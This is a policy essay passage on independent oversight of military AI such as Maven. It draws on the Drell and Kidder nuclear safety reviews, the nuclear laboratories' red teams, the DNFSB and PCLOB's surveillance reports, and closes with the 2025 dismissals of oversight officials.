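Under most of these arrangements, the programme office could still decide that an evaluator chosen and paid by someone else had no need to know, and refuse to show its system. DOT&E's director has a statutory right to the department's test records and data. If DOT&E sponsored the professor and ran the lottery, the professor could work under that authority instead of asking Maven's owner for permission. Congress would first have to protect DOT&E's outside contracts from another cut like the one in 2025.

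## Outside reviews of nuclear weapon safety

Congress has already sponsored cleared outsiders to review the safety of nuclear weapons, a subject more secret than Maven. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists how likely American nuclear weapons were to explode or scatter plutonium by accident. A weapons physicist then reviewed the same subject for other members of Congress. Both reviews had public versions, and the reviewers agreed about most of the technical faults. They had some advantages that reviewers of military AI would lack, including numerical limits on failure that the government had set in 1968.

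### Who asked, and what the reviewers could see

On 27 February 1990, the directors of the laboratories that design nuclear warheads raised safety concerns at a House hearing. According to von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, they wanted the Air Force to stop loading a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, onto bombers waiting on runways, and they said the nuclear artillery shells in Europe needed urgent modifications.

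The committee's leaders wrote to Energy Secretary James Watkins on 3 May that they had appointed a panel. Its chair was Sidney Drell of Stanford University, a long-time government adviser on security. The other members were Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley, another long-time adviser, and John Foster of the defence contractor TRW, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

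The letter asked Watkins for full access to his department, its laboratories and any studies under way. He promised full cooperation, and the committee let the panel decide what it needed to complete the review. Livermore was briefing the three men by 19 June, less than seven weeks after the letter. They had worked around nuclear weapons for decades, so they probably did not wait long for clearances.

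Congress chose the panel rather than leaving the choice to the department under review, but the members had ties to the weapons programme. They recommended more research on safer warheads, which would have meant more work for the laboratory that Foster, a panel member, had once run.

### What the Drell panel found

In a typical warhead, chemical explosive surrounds a plutonium core and compresses it to start the nuclear explosion. A fire or crash could set off the chemical explosive alone. This would not cause a nuclear explosion, but it could spread plutonium dust over about 100 square kilometres. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the House Armed Services Committee panel's report, credits the military with a good record. No accident had produced a nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium since 1968.

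The panel was most worried about the W69, the SRAM-A missile's warhead, which lacked modern protection against stray electrical signals. A bomber carrying the missile might catch fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft might crash into the bomber. Officials had heard warnings about these risks since 1974.

Up to eight W88 warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage motor of the new Trident II submarine missile, and the motor's propellant can detonate. If a loading accident detonated the propellant, fragments might set off the chemical explosive in the warheads.

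A less sensitive explosive was available that took an impact of at least 1,200 miles an hour to detonate, compared with about 100 for the conventional kind. But it had only two-thirds of the energy per pound. Using it would have meant a lower yield, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. In 1983 officials decided that the extra safety did not justify these losses. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent.

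The panel found that the government lacked the data to show whether the Trident II missile met modern safety standards. It did not call the missile unsafe, but it asked for a prompt decision on whether to redesign it. Production of the missile's W88 warhead had stopped because a plutonium plant had shut down, so this was a convenient time to decide.

The public report says that new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown a higher risk of accidental nuclear explosions in some warheads than designers had believed, but it does not name the warheads and leaves the assessment of individual weapons to a classified section. Von Hippel worked out from another public review that the problem was with the artillery shells.

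The panel also asked why known faults had gone uncorrected for so long. Reviews in 1985 and 1988 had already criticized the delays. Part of the reason was that the military service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main groups that considered its safety, and most of their members usually reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired a third committee that included two-star members, so pressing a safety complaint could have damaged his career.

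As a remedy, the panel proposed that red teams from the Defense and Energy departments review every weapon. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could join its red team. A team that could not settle a dispute with the designers could take it as far as the two Secretaries. In any dispute, the panel wanted the designers to prove the weapon safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence of danger. Under a similar rule, Maven's owner could not cite the lack of public evidence of mistakes as a reason to keep using Maven.

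### What the government changed

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers on 8 June 1990, six months before the panel reported. The Washington Post had run six articles on warhead safety between 23 and 29 May. The laboratory directors' testimony must have helped too, but officials had received warnings for 16 years and acted within ten days of the last article. The panel noted in its report that the decision followed public disclosure.

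The best evidence of the panel's own influence is that Navy crews began loading Trident missiles into submarines before attaching the warheads, so an accident while loading a missile could no longer set off its warheads. This removed one of the panel's main concerns without requiring a new warhead or reducing the missile's range.

Larger improvements came when the Cold War ended. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its nuclear artillery, take its bombers off alert and speed up the retirement of older weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995) quotes a Pentagon official who told Congress in 1994 that the stockpile was becoming safer "simply because we are retiring older weapons". The panel had recommended retiring or modifying such weapons, but the government might have retired many of them anyway.

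In November 1991 a British defence minister told Parliament that a government group would review the safety of British nuclear weapons in light of the panel's findings (Hansard, 1991).

### Ray Kidder's second review

In November 1990 Senator Edward Kennedy and other members of Congress asked the Livermore laboratory to have its physicist Ray Kidder do a second review, which they called an independent "peer review" of the Drell panel's work. They wanted Kidder to have access to staff, databases, test records and the briefings the panel had received. Other laboratory staff could comment on his analysis, and he could reply.

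Kidder's employer designed some of the warheads he was judging, which would normally be a serious weakness, but his conclusions went against its interests. Von Hippel writes that safety had become the laboratories' main argument against a nuclear test ban. Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that 10 to 20 more tests would be enough to bring the weapons that were staying in service up to modern standards. The members of Congress who chose him favoured a test ban and knew his earlier work, so they probably knew roughly what he would conclude.

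Kidder published a table grading warheads by their safety features. It covers the 11 types he expected to remain if the government sped up retirements and withdrew its short-range weapons from Europe.

| Grade | Safety features | Types |
|---|---|---|
| A | Modern electrical protection, less sensitive explosive, and a core that can withstand an aircraft fuel fire | 2 |
| B | The first two | 6 |
| C | Modern electrical protection only | 3 |

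The W88, which entered the stockpile in 1990, got a C, while a strategic bomb from 1983 got an A. The public version of the report replaced some explosive yields with asterisks, but readers could still see that newer weapons were not always graded safer. The grades show how many protections a warhead has, not how likely an accident is. A warhead with a C that is kept on a submarine could be less dangerous than one with a B that is kept beside a busy runway.

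Kidder found that the panel's report concentrated on the Trident II missile and largely overlooked the older Trident I, which raised essentially the same concerns. The Navy had deployed far more Trident I missiles.

Kidder also disagreed with some of the panel's remedies. The panel wanted fire-resistant cores in all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft. Kidder calculated that this would mean rebuilding many existing weapons and testing at least one of each of five types. He proposed instead to stop flying nuclear weapons in peacetime and to keep them away from operating runways and from aircraft that were refuelling or starting their engines. Aircraft had been involved in 84 percent of the recorded accidents.

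The panel also suggested studying warheads that would keep the plutonium apart from the explosive until shortly before use. Kidder replied that the laboratories had worked on such designs for at least 15 years without a practical result.

Von Hippel attributes the disagreement partly to politics. Kidder thought a test ban was important, while the panel did not discuss one and seemed to fear that a plutonium accident would turn the public against nuclear weapons. Reviewers of a targeting system could likewise agree that it fails to identify 5 percent of hospitals but disagree about whether to withdraw it or add a second check.

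In December Kidder (1991) updated his assessment to account for Bush's cuts. The cuts included most of the changes he had asked for, except a ban on transporting warheads by air. Three missile warheads, including the W88, would still lack the less sensitive explosive. He now estimated that upgrading all three would take 11 to 13 tests.

### How designers argue for one in a million

Both reviews could measure the weapons against limits that a Defense Department official set out in 1968. The limits apply before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use. In normal conditions, the chance that a faulty component causes a nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million.

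A separate rule covers fires and impacts that set off the chemical explosive. If the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. A warhead that meets this limit is called "one-point safe". The warhead's basic design must meet it without an added safety device. In 1990 there was no numerical limit for scattering plutonium.

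Trials alone could not establish these rates. Under the 3/*n* rule, it would take about three million trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million, and about three billion to support a rate below one in a billion. Los Alamos carried out 35 very small nuclear experiments on this question between 1958 and 1961. Even if these had been random, independent accidents with no failures, they would have supported only a failure rate below about 8 percent.

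Designers base the case for a warhead's safety on physical barriers. In a modern warhead, a sealed region isolates the electrical parts needed for detonation. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded input from the operator, and the other when it senses motion that matches the weapon's flight. An ordinary electrical fault should not produce either signal.

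The panel reported that tests and detailed analysis gave confidence that a single strong link would fail less than once in a thousand accidents. If the two strong links fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting the one-in-a-thousand figure takes about 3,000 trials of each link without a failure, and these trials can be run without a complete warhead.

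The argument depends on the links failing independently. If one accident in 10,000 were hot enough to defeat both at once, the overall rate would be about one in 10,000, 100 times the limit. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part the weapon cannot detonate without, such as a capacitor. The weak link stops working at a lower temperature than would defeat the strong links, so a severe fire should disable the weapon before it becomes dangerous.

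To check one-point safety, designers first use simulations to find the point where a detonation would be most dangerous, then test the warhead there. If it passes, it should also pass at the less dangerous points, so designers need far fewer tests than they would with random sampling.

The results of a simulation are only as good as its physics, and the older two-dimensional simulations had sometimes been misleading. The panel concluded that nobody could confirm a rate of one in a million for every possible accident. Experiments and analysis could increase confidence in that rate, and the red teams would look for accidents that the designers had not considered.

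### Challenge teams between the laboratories

The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992. It then relied more on computer models, laboratory experiments and inspections of stored weapons, as GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires the responsible officials to assess every type of nuclear weapon each year.

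Three national laboratories do much of this work. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts, and Sandia is responsible for most of the other parts. The 2018 edition of the U.S. Code requires the head of each laboratory to set up red teams that include experts from the other two. According to PolicyRisk, these teams review and challenge their laboratory's assessment and report to its head.

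The government may also set up "dual validation teams" of experts from the other laboratories. Unlike a red team, which reviews someone else's work, these teams can repeat it. The law lets them see all the inspection and underground test data, make their own calculations and carry out their own experiments.

Each laboratory's director signs an annual letter on the weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* explains that the letter goes through internal and external peer review and eventually reaches the president, who sends it to Congress.

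These red teams are less independent than the ones the Drell panel proposed. They report to the director whose assessment they are criticising, whereas the panel wanted red teams to have a route to the Secretaries. All three laboratories also work for the Energy Department. Still, Los Alamos and Livermore have long competed to design warheads, so each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Each also knows that the other will later review its work, which could make it more careful or more lenient.

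The Defense Department could similarly ask engineers from one company that supplies its language models to attack another supplier's model. They would know better than most officials where to look. But these companies compete for the same contracts and may be unwilling to show each other their weights. They would also have a reason to exaggerate what they found, so government staff would need to rerun the attacks before anyone relied on the results.

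### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because of concerns about workers and residents near nuclear weapons plants. In *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Sosson (2026) describes its job as giving independent advice to the Energy Secretary, who both operates and regulates the plants. The board reviews the safety of sites such as the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, so it would not have assessed a warhead on a bomber.

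The board is meant to have five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The board mainly issues formal recommendations, which it sends by letter to the Energy Secretary. The Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, notes that the board cannot regulate the Energy Department. The Secretary can reject a recommendation but has to answer it publicly. A similar rule for military AI would make a programme office explain why it had ignored a warning, even if nobody could order it to stop.

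The board needs three members to make formal recommendations, and it has one. It lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden, and had only just regained it when Joyce Connery's departure in early 2025 broke it again. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Thomas Summers finished his second term on 18 October 2025. This left Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as acting chair and the only member.

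GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* explains that a 2019 law, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, generally stops members from staying past their terms. Before Summers left, he delegated some powers to senior staff, including the authority to require reports from the Energy Department. But GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the board could offer little more than nonbinding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review. That year ended in early 2026.

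The board's staff still inspect the plants but have had trouble getting information. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the chair wrote to Congress in the summer to complain that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaign text reposted by nuclear-news, says the department also denied the board access at Los Alamos, which is increasing its production of plutonium cores.

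The board's founding law did not stop presidents of both parties from weakening the board by leaving seats empty. A law creating a similar board for military AI could let members serve until their replacements arrive, and let staff keep publishing findings if the board loses its quorum. The law would also need a quick way to settle disputes over access.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear weapons change slowly enough for a long review to be useful. The Drell panel took about seven months, and a type of artillery shell that had entered service in 1956 was still in the stockpile the year after the review. The Defense Department has a 30-day target for new models, so a seven-month review of a language model in Maven could be out of date before it was finished. Reviewers could spend their time on the parts that change less often, such as the controls around the model and how operators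 check its output.

The 1968 limits also gave the reviewers a standard to measure against. For a targeting system, officials would first have to agree on how often it may recommend striking a hospital or miss an enemy tank. Nuclear safety has an easier goal because nobody wants a bomb to explode in storage, whereas a commander may accept more false alarms to miss fewer tanks. Even a disputed limit for AI would be better than none, since the Drell panel admitted that nuclear safety had no clear answer to "How safe is safe enough?" either.

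Nuclear weapon safety also has a larger supply of cleared experts than military AI. Congress could call on people who had spent their careers on warheads, and the three laboratories still employ specialists who can check each other's work. The panel complained that even this field was too narrow, because most of the experts worked for a few laboratories and contractors. The problem is worse in military AI, where many experts on language models work for the vendors or have no clearance.

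The argument from barriers is the most useful idea to borrow from nuclear weapon safety, but it is harder to make for AI. Suppose a model wrongly recommends a protected site, such as a hospital, once in 100 recommendations. A separate program checks each target against a map and misses one such mistake in 1,000, and an analyst then misses one in ten of the rest. If these failures are independent, one recommendation in a million is a mistake that passes both checks. But if the program and the analyst use the same map, and it omits one protected site in 50, the rate rises to about one in 5,000. At Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day, that would be about one such mistake a day.

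The worst case is also harder to find for a language model than for a warhead. Designers know from physics which fires and impacts to worry about, but machine learning has no comparable theory. Unlike an accidental fire, an enemy can also search for inputs that defeat both the model and its checks. Evaluators could make a stronger case for the program that checks the map, because it can be simple enough to test thoroughly.

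Reviewers of military AI have one advantage, because a busy targeting system probably makes mistakes every day, whereas the designers of nuclear weapons have no accidental nuclear explosions to study. If the department keeps good logs and investigates strikes properly, a cleared reviewer can count real failures and compare them with the test results.

Kidder's review also suggests adding a second reviewer to any cleared evaluation. This takes little extra work, because the agency can reuse the briefings and records it prepared for the first team. A reviewer with a clearance and a different sponsor might notice, for example, that the first team had studied the newest version of Maven and overlooked an older one that more units were still using.

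## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model

The Drell panel's work ended when it reported, but Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) as a standing board of cleared outsiders to keep reviewing counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014 it published a report of more than 200 pages on a secret surveillance programme and said it knew of no attack the programme had directly helped to stop. The public has no comparable report on Maven. A similar board could check whether a military AI system has been as useful as officials claim. But PCLOB works by reading files and questioning officials, and a board that worked the same way could do little to establish a figure such as Maven's false alarm rate if nobody in the government had measured it.

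### What the law gives the board

President George W. Bush created the first version of the board by executive order in August 2004, after the 9/11 Commission called for one. Its 22 members represented government bodies, including the Defense and Justice departments, and it met six times. Congress replaced it that December with a board inside the White House, and in 2007 turned that into an independent agency. All five seats then stayed empty from January 2008 until August 2012. The chair, David Medine, took office on 29 May 2013, a week before the Guardian began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

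The current law, *42 USC 2000ee*, gives the board a full-time chair and four members paid by the day. The table compares the law's main provisions with the six parts of independence.

| Part | What the law provides | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The president appoints members with the Senate's consent; no more than three can belong to one party, and none can hold another federal job | The president can leave seats empty, and the board needs three members for a quorum |
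| Funding | Congress provides the money | The law sets no minimum |
| Access | All relevant records, including classified ones, and interviews with any federal employee | Covert action is off limits |
| Method | The board decides what it needs to see | It can review only counterterrorism, and mainly for its effects on privacy and civil liberties |
| Publication | At least two reports a year, unclassified "to the greatest extent possible" | Agencies decide what stays classified |
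| Removal | Six-year terms, after which members can stay for up to a year | No clause limits the president's power to dismiss members, as he did to three of them in January 2025 |

The access rule is the best part of the law to copy. If the board considers an agency's refusal of a request unreasonable, it reports the refusal to the head of the agency, who "shall ensure" that the board gets what it needs. For Maven, this would move the need-to-know decision from the programme office to the Defense Secretary. The law also requires agencies to help the board's members and staff get clearances quickly. Under a similar rule, a reviewer would not have to ask Palantir to sponsor a clearance.

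If the Secretary also refused, however, the board could not compel disclosure, because its subpoena power does not cover federal agencies. Agencies also do not automatically tell the board everything relevant. In 2014, the board had to recommend that the Attorney General give it copies of surveillance reports that several committees of Congress already received.

If a majority of its members vote to do so, the board can ask the Attorney General to subpoena a company or a private person, but it cannot issue a subpoena itself. The Attorney General has 30 days to issue the subpoena or explain in writing why not, and must tell the Judiciary committees of Congress about any refusal. A member of the administration can therefore block an inquiry into its own programmes. This would be a bigger problem for military AI than for surveillance, because vendors may hold the weights and training records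 that a reviewer needs.

The exclusion of covert action also leaves a gap. If the CIA used a targeting model in a covert drone strike, a board with PCLOB's powers would have no right to information about it.

### How the board tested a claim of success

The Guardian's first story revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The NSA relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records for an investigation. Every day, phone companies sent the NSA the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what the callers said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

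Before searching the database for a number, an NSA official had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. An analyst could then see every number it had been in contact with, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 50 new contacts, these three steps, or "hops", would reach 127,550 numbers, while two hops would reach 2,550.

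On 12 June 2013, thirteen senators from both parties asked the board for an unclassified report. The board took just over seven months, about as long as the Drell panel. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes the work. Intelligence agencies gave the members classified briefings, secret court opinions and inspector general reports. The NSA also demonstrated the system. The members heard from phone companies, former judges of the surveillance court, and critics of the programme as well.

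Officials had compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism events in which Section 215 or another surveillance law, Section 702, had "contributed to a success story". Only 12 involved Section 215. For each of the 12, the board asked what the phone records had added and whether investigators could have learned the same thing by requesting the records of particular suspects. It then sorted the cases by the kind of benefit, counting some more than once.

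| Possible benefit of the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect was in the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

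Officials had often cited Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA discovered Zazi through emails he had sent to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI followed him from Colorado to New York. He abandoned the plan after learning about the investigation. The phone records database supplied a new number for one accomplice, but the FBI already knew about him from other sources. It did not arrest him until January 2010, so the database's speed made no apparent difference.

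The records arguably identified only one suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident later convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone number and one in Somalia that it was tracking. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number had already come up in other open cases, so the board thought agents might well have found him anyway. It also doubted that the NSA had needed the whole country's records to trace the contacts of one Somali number.

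The board considered two arguments for keeping the programme despite this record. Some officials argued that it could have exposed one of the 11 September hijackers, who had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for records of its calls. Others compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The board pointed out that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks, including the subway plot.

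This is a good way to check a claim that a secret system works. The agencies chose the cases, presumably their best, and even these showed little benefit. Impressive cases would have been harder to interpret, because a list of successes leaves out the failures.

A board could ask the Defense Department for Maven's 12 greatest successes and use the logs to check whether analysts had already found each target. The vehicle that Maven detected during the 2019 Baghdadi raid would probably count as a contribution, but if the survivor's account is right, the case was also a disaster. To find out how often that happens, the board would need a random sample of Maven's detections, including those that officials would rather not discuss.

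### The dissent and the vote in Congress

The board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The law covers records relevant to an investigation, whereas the NSA was collecting records before they had any connection to one. The board recommended ending the programme and deleting the database. In the meantime, it wanted the NSA to keep records for three years instead of five and to search two hops instead of three.

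Two of the five members disagreed with the majority about the law. One, Rachel Brand, thought the courts should decide the question, and more than a dozen judges had already approved the programme. She also thought the threat to privacy was small, because the database contained no names and analysts looked at only a tiny fraction of the records. She supported the interim limits but not a shutdown without an adequate replacement. She still called the report possibly the most thorough published account of the programme, so she objected more to its conclusions than to its description.

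The board let intelligence agencies check parts of the draft for factual mistakes, but did not show them the conclusions in those parts. Officials also reviewed the report for classified information. The board says none of the resulting changes affected its analysis or recommendations. The White House saw a nearly final version of the conclusions about three weeks before publication, though the board says nobody outside it reviewed their substance. A board for military AI could also let a programme office check facts without seeing the conclusions, so that the office could correct errors such as a wrong date without negotiating over the findings.

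A year later, the government had still not ended the programme, according to the board's progress report, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams (2015). Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and let the government request them under narrower court orders. The act also created the surveillance court's list of outside lawyers, which resembles the panel of "special advocates" the board had proposed.

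The board's work was only one reason Congress ended the bulk programme. Section 215 was about to expire, so Congress had to decide whether to renew it, and a federal appeals court had ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme. But the board had rebutted the best argument for keeping it, that it stopped attacks. Legislators without access to the classified files could not have checked that claim themselves.

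The board also had an easier case than a board might have with the next secret programme, because Snowden had already exposed the phone records programme and the government had confirmed it before the board reported. The board noted that almost all of the official disclosures concerned programmes that someone had leaked. Its report therefore shows that a cleared board can add a great deal to an existing public debate, but provides little evidence that a board could start one.

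### The two reviews of Section 702

Section 702 lets the government compel American companies to help it collect the messages and calls of foreigners abroad. This collection can also include the messages of Americans who communicate with those foreigners. Before Snowden's leak, the board had chosen to review Section 702.

For its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), PCLOB asked intelligence agencies to declassify additional facts, and they agreed to release many of them. The report explains the programme in considerable detail. Under PRISM, the government gives an internet company a target's email address and receives the messages sent to or from it. Under upstream collection, the NSA gets data from the companies that run the networks carrying the traffic, which at the time included messages that merely mentioned a target's address.

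The board judged this programme much more favourably, finding the information valuable and seeing no evidence of intentional abuse. This makes its harsh verdict on the phone records more convincing, because the same five people, using much the same method, had not opposed all surveillance.

The board could not determine how many Americans' communications the programme collected, and described the scope as "unknown and potentially large". A reviewer of Maven would have the same difficulty if the department had never counted its false alarms. It would be useful for the reviewer to report that the number was missing, but someone would still have to run the test to obtain it.

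The board published another report on Section 702 in September 2023. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance, quotes the report's total of close to five million FBI searches for information about Americans between 2019 and 2022. The board had received "little justification" of their value. Brennan Center's *Civil Liberties Advocates’ Statement on PCLOB Section 702 Report* (2023) also quotes a passage about tens of thousands of searches related to civil unrest that broke the rules between November 2020 and December 2021.

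The two figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable error rate. But figures like these are missing for Maven. Counts of its recommendations and known mistakes would help an enemy much less than a list of the conditions in which Maven fails.

All five members agreed that the programme was valuable (The Washington Times, 2023), but they disagreed about how to control it. The three Democrats wanted agencies to get a court's approval before reading Americans' messages. The two Republicans voted against the whole report and issued their own statement, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The law requires the board to include minority views in its reports to Congress, so readers could compare the two positions.

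Although the vote split along party lines, the Democratic majority went against a president of its own party, which suggests that its members weren't following orders. Tucker reports that Biden administration officials opposed the majority's recommendation because it could slow urgent investigations. Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024 without the requirement, after the House rejected it in a 212–212 tie.

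Members of a military AI board might divide in a similar way over how many mistakes are acceptable in war. If they had a good test, they would be less likely to disagree about how many mistakes an AI system makes.

### PCLOB's work on AI, and a proposal to extend it

The 2021 commission wanted to strengthen PCLOB's role in overseeing AI, and the board has done some preparatory work on the subject. In May 2024 it asked the public for comments on the use of AI in counterterrorism. EPIC (2024) replied that some technology, such as facial recognition, should not be used for surveillance at all. *Caution ahead*, an article in The Hill by members of the board and members of the 2021 commission, supported a temporary government task force on the risks of AI to rights and freedoms.

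The board has since had trouble doing any work that needs a vote. Its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers its own use of AI, says the board had no quorum that September.

The most detailed proposal for using PCLOB as a template is Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published during the Biden administration. The White House had set rules for the government's use of AI, including notice to the people affected, but had exempted national security systems, from domestic intelligence to autonomous weapons. In response, the article suggests that Congress either extend PCLOB's remit to all AI in these systems or create a new body to oversee it.

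The overseer would examine a system from the decision to use it through any later changes. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system whose benefits did not outweigh the risks to people's rights. Each agency would appoint a senior official to tell the overseer about existing and planned systems, because it can't request records of systems it doesn't know about. Congress would also state explicitly that the overseer's access covered training data, test procedures and the models themselves, a change Congress considered for PCLOB in 2021.

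Just Security acknowledges PCLOB's weaknesses. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, while the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had more than 17 times as much. According to the article, the board had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments, or about one publication a year since it began work in 2012. The article attributes some of this slowness to part-time membership and recommends that every member of the new body work full time.

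The article also proposes requiring the overseer to seek declassification of its reports. PCLOB must publish as much as secrecy allows, but the law doesn't require it to challenge an agency's view of what is secret. Critics, including one of the board's members, complained that it had not sought declassification of its report on XKeyscore, an NSA programme.

Most of these changes would help with military AI too. But the proposal is mainly about privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and it would have the overseer examine audits done by others. With access to the model, the overseer could run its own tests, but only if Congress also gave it the staff and equipment.

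### What a board for military AI would need

PCLOB has no general authority over weapons. Its remit covers actions "to protect the Nation from terrorism", which Just Security interprets as including military programmes. On that reading, the board could perhaps have reviewed Maven's part in the Baghdadi raid, but not in the air campaign against Iran. Even for the raid, its review would have been about privacy and civil liberties, which are not an obvious basis for asking whether a model can tell a farm vehicle from a military one.

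A new law would therefore have to define the board's remit by what the AI does. Senator Gillibrand's bill offers a suitable definition, a class of "high-consequence" applications that includes target recommendation. The law should also let the board ask whether a system works, whether it stays within its instructions and whether operators catch its mistakes. PCLOB's members must have expertise in privacy and civil liberties. A military AI board would need some of that expertise, along with people who know how to test software and people who have worked in a targeting cell.

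The largest difference from PCLOB would be in staffing. Suppose the board followed ten systems that use language models and tested each one four times a year, with 3,000 cases in each test. If an expert took ten minutes to grade a case, each test would need 500 hours of grading and the whole programme 20,000 hours a year. That is full-time work for about 11 people, equal to nearly half of PCLOB's staff in 2023, and it doesn't include writing the tests or questioning officials. Grading only a sample of the answers would reduce the work but make rare failures harder to find.

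Recruiting these people would be difficult on government pay. The law lets PCLOB hire outside the normal civil service rules, but limits its salaries. It can also hire temporary consultants and borrow federal employees without paying the agencies they come from. Borrowing language-model testers from CAISI would be a quick way to start, but borrowing them from the Chief Digital and AI Office would be a mistake, because they would later return to the office that owns Maven.

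The law would also need to explicitly let the board test the system, since a right to "records" may not include a right to use it. The board should be able to run the version soldiers use on its own test cases and to plant errors during exercises. It should choose the sample it reviews from the logs of past recommendations. It should also be able to subpoena material from a vendor without the Attorney General's permission, or the department could require the vendor's cooperation in the purchase contract.

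PCLOB can only advise, and the phone records programme continued for more than a year after the board recommended ending it. At the pace of Maven's targeting, a serious fault could do a lot of harm in that time. Giving a military AI board a veto over weapons would be hard to justify in a war, because its members would not answer for the military consequences. A reasonable compromise would be to give the Defense Secretary a deadline to either fix a serious fault or explain in writing why not, and to send the defence committees a copy of the explanation.

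Congress may not pay for a full laboratory. A cheaper board could leave most testing to DOT&E and repeat a random tenth of the office's tests with different cases. If testers didn't know which results the board would check, they would have a reason to be careful with all of them, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. The board would still need its own secure computers and several engineers, but it could stay close to PCLOB's size.

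## The 2025 removals of inspectors general and board members

A board of outsiders with security clearances can recheck weapons tests only while its members keep their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the four members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). That month he also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, Robert Storch. Inspectors general audit and investigate their own agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. Court rulings since then have left Congress few ways to prevent such dismissals, so anyone designing an evaluator for military AI has to plan for them.

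### What happened in January 2025

On 21 January, the day after the inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed PCLOB members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. When they did not resign, the White House dismissed them without citing a cause, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her seat. Her term was due to end days later, MeriTalk reports, and she did not join the lawsuit that followed.

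Only the Republican Beth Williams remained, which left the board without a quorum. Its staff could still work, but the board could not adopt another report like the one on the phone records programme. The law's cap on members from one party limits whom a president can appoint, but it did not stop this president from removing all the members of the other party.

The inspectors general received dismissal emails on 24 January. *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump administration*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer, reports that the identical two-sentence messages cited unspecified "changing priorities". Only two cabinet agencies kept their inspectors general. *Storch v. Hegseth*, a case history from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that the dismissed officials' agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks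 and buildings.

In 2020 Trump dismissed two inspectors general because he had lost confidence in them, and gave Congress no fuller explanation when it asked, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress tried to prevent further removals of this kind with a 2022 law that required 30 days' notice to Congress and "detailed and case-specific reasons". In 2025 Congress received no notice, and one sentence about priorities for all 17 people hardly meets the requirement for case-specific reasons.

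An inspector general's office has a single head and needs no quorum, so when the head is removed, a deputy can take over and the auditors can keep working. The Defense Department's office continued under an acting head, and in December 2025 it published a report criticizing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss air strikes in Yemen. That was a hard subject to take on, though one report doesn't prove that the office was as bold as before.

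The president also chooses the replacements. By May 2025, he had nominated new inspectors general for four of the eight agencies whose former inspectors general had sued, but not yet for Defense.

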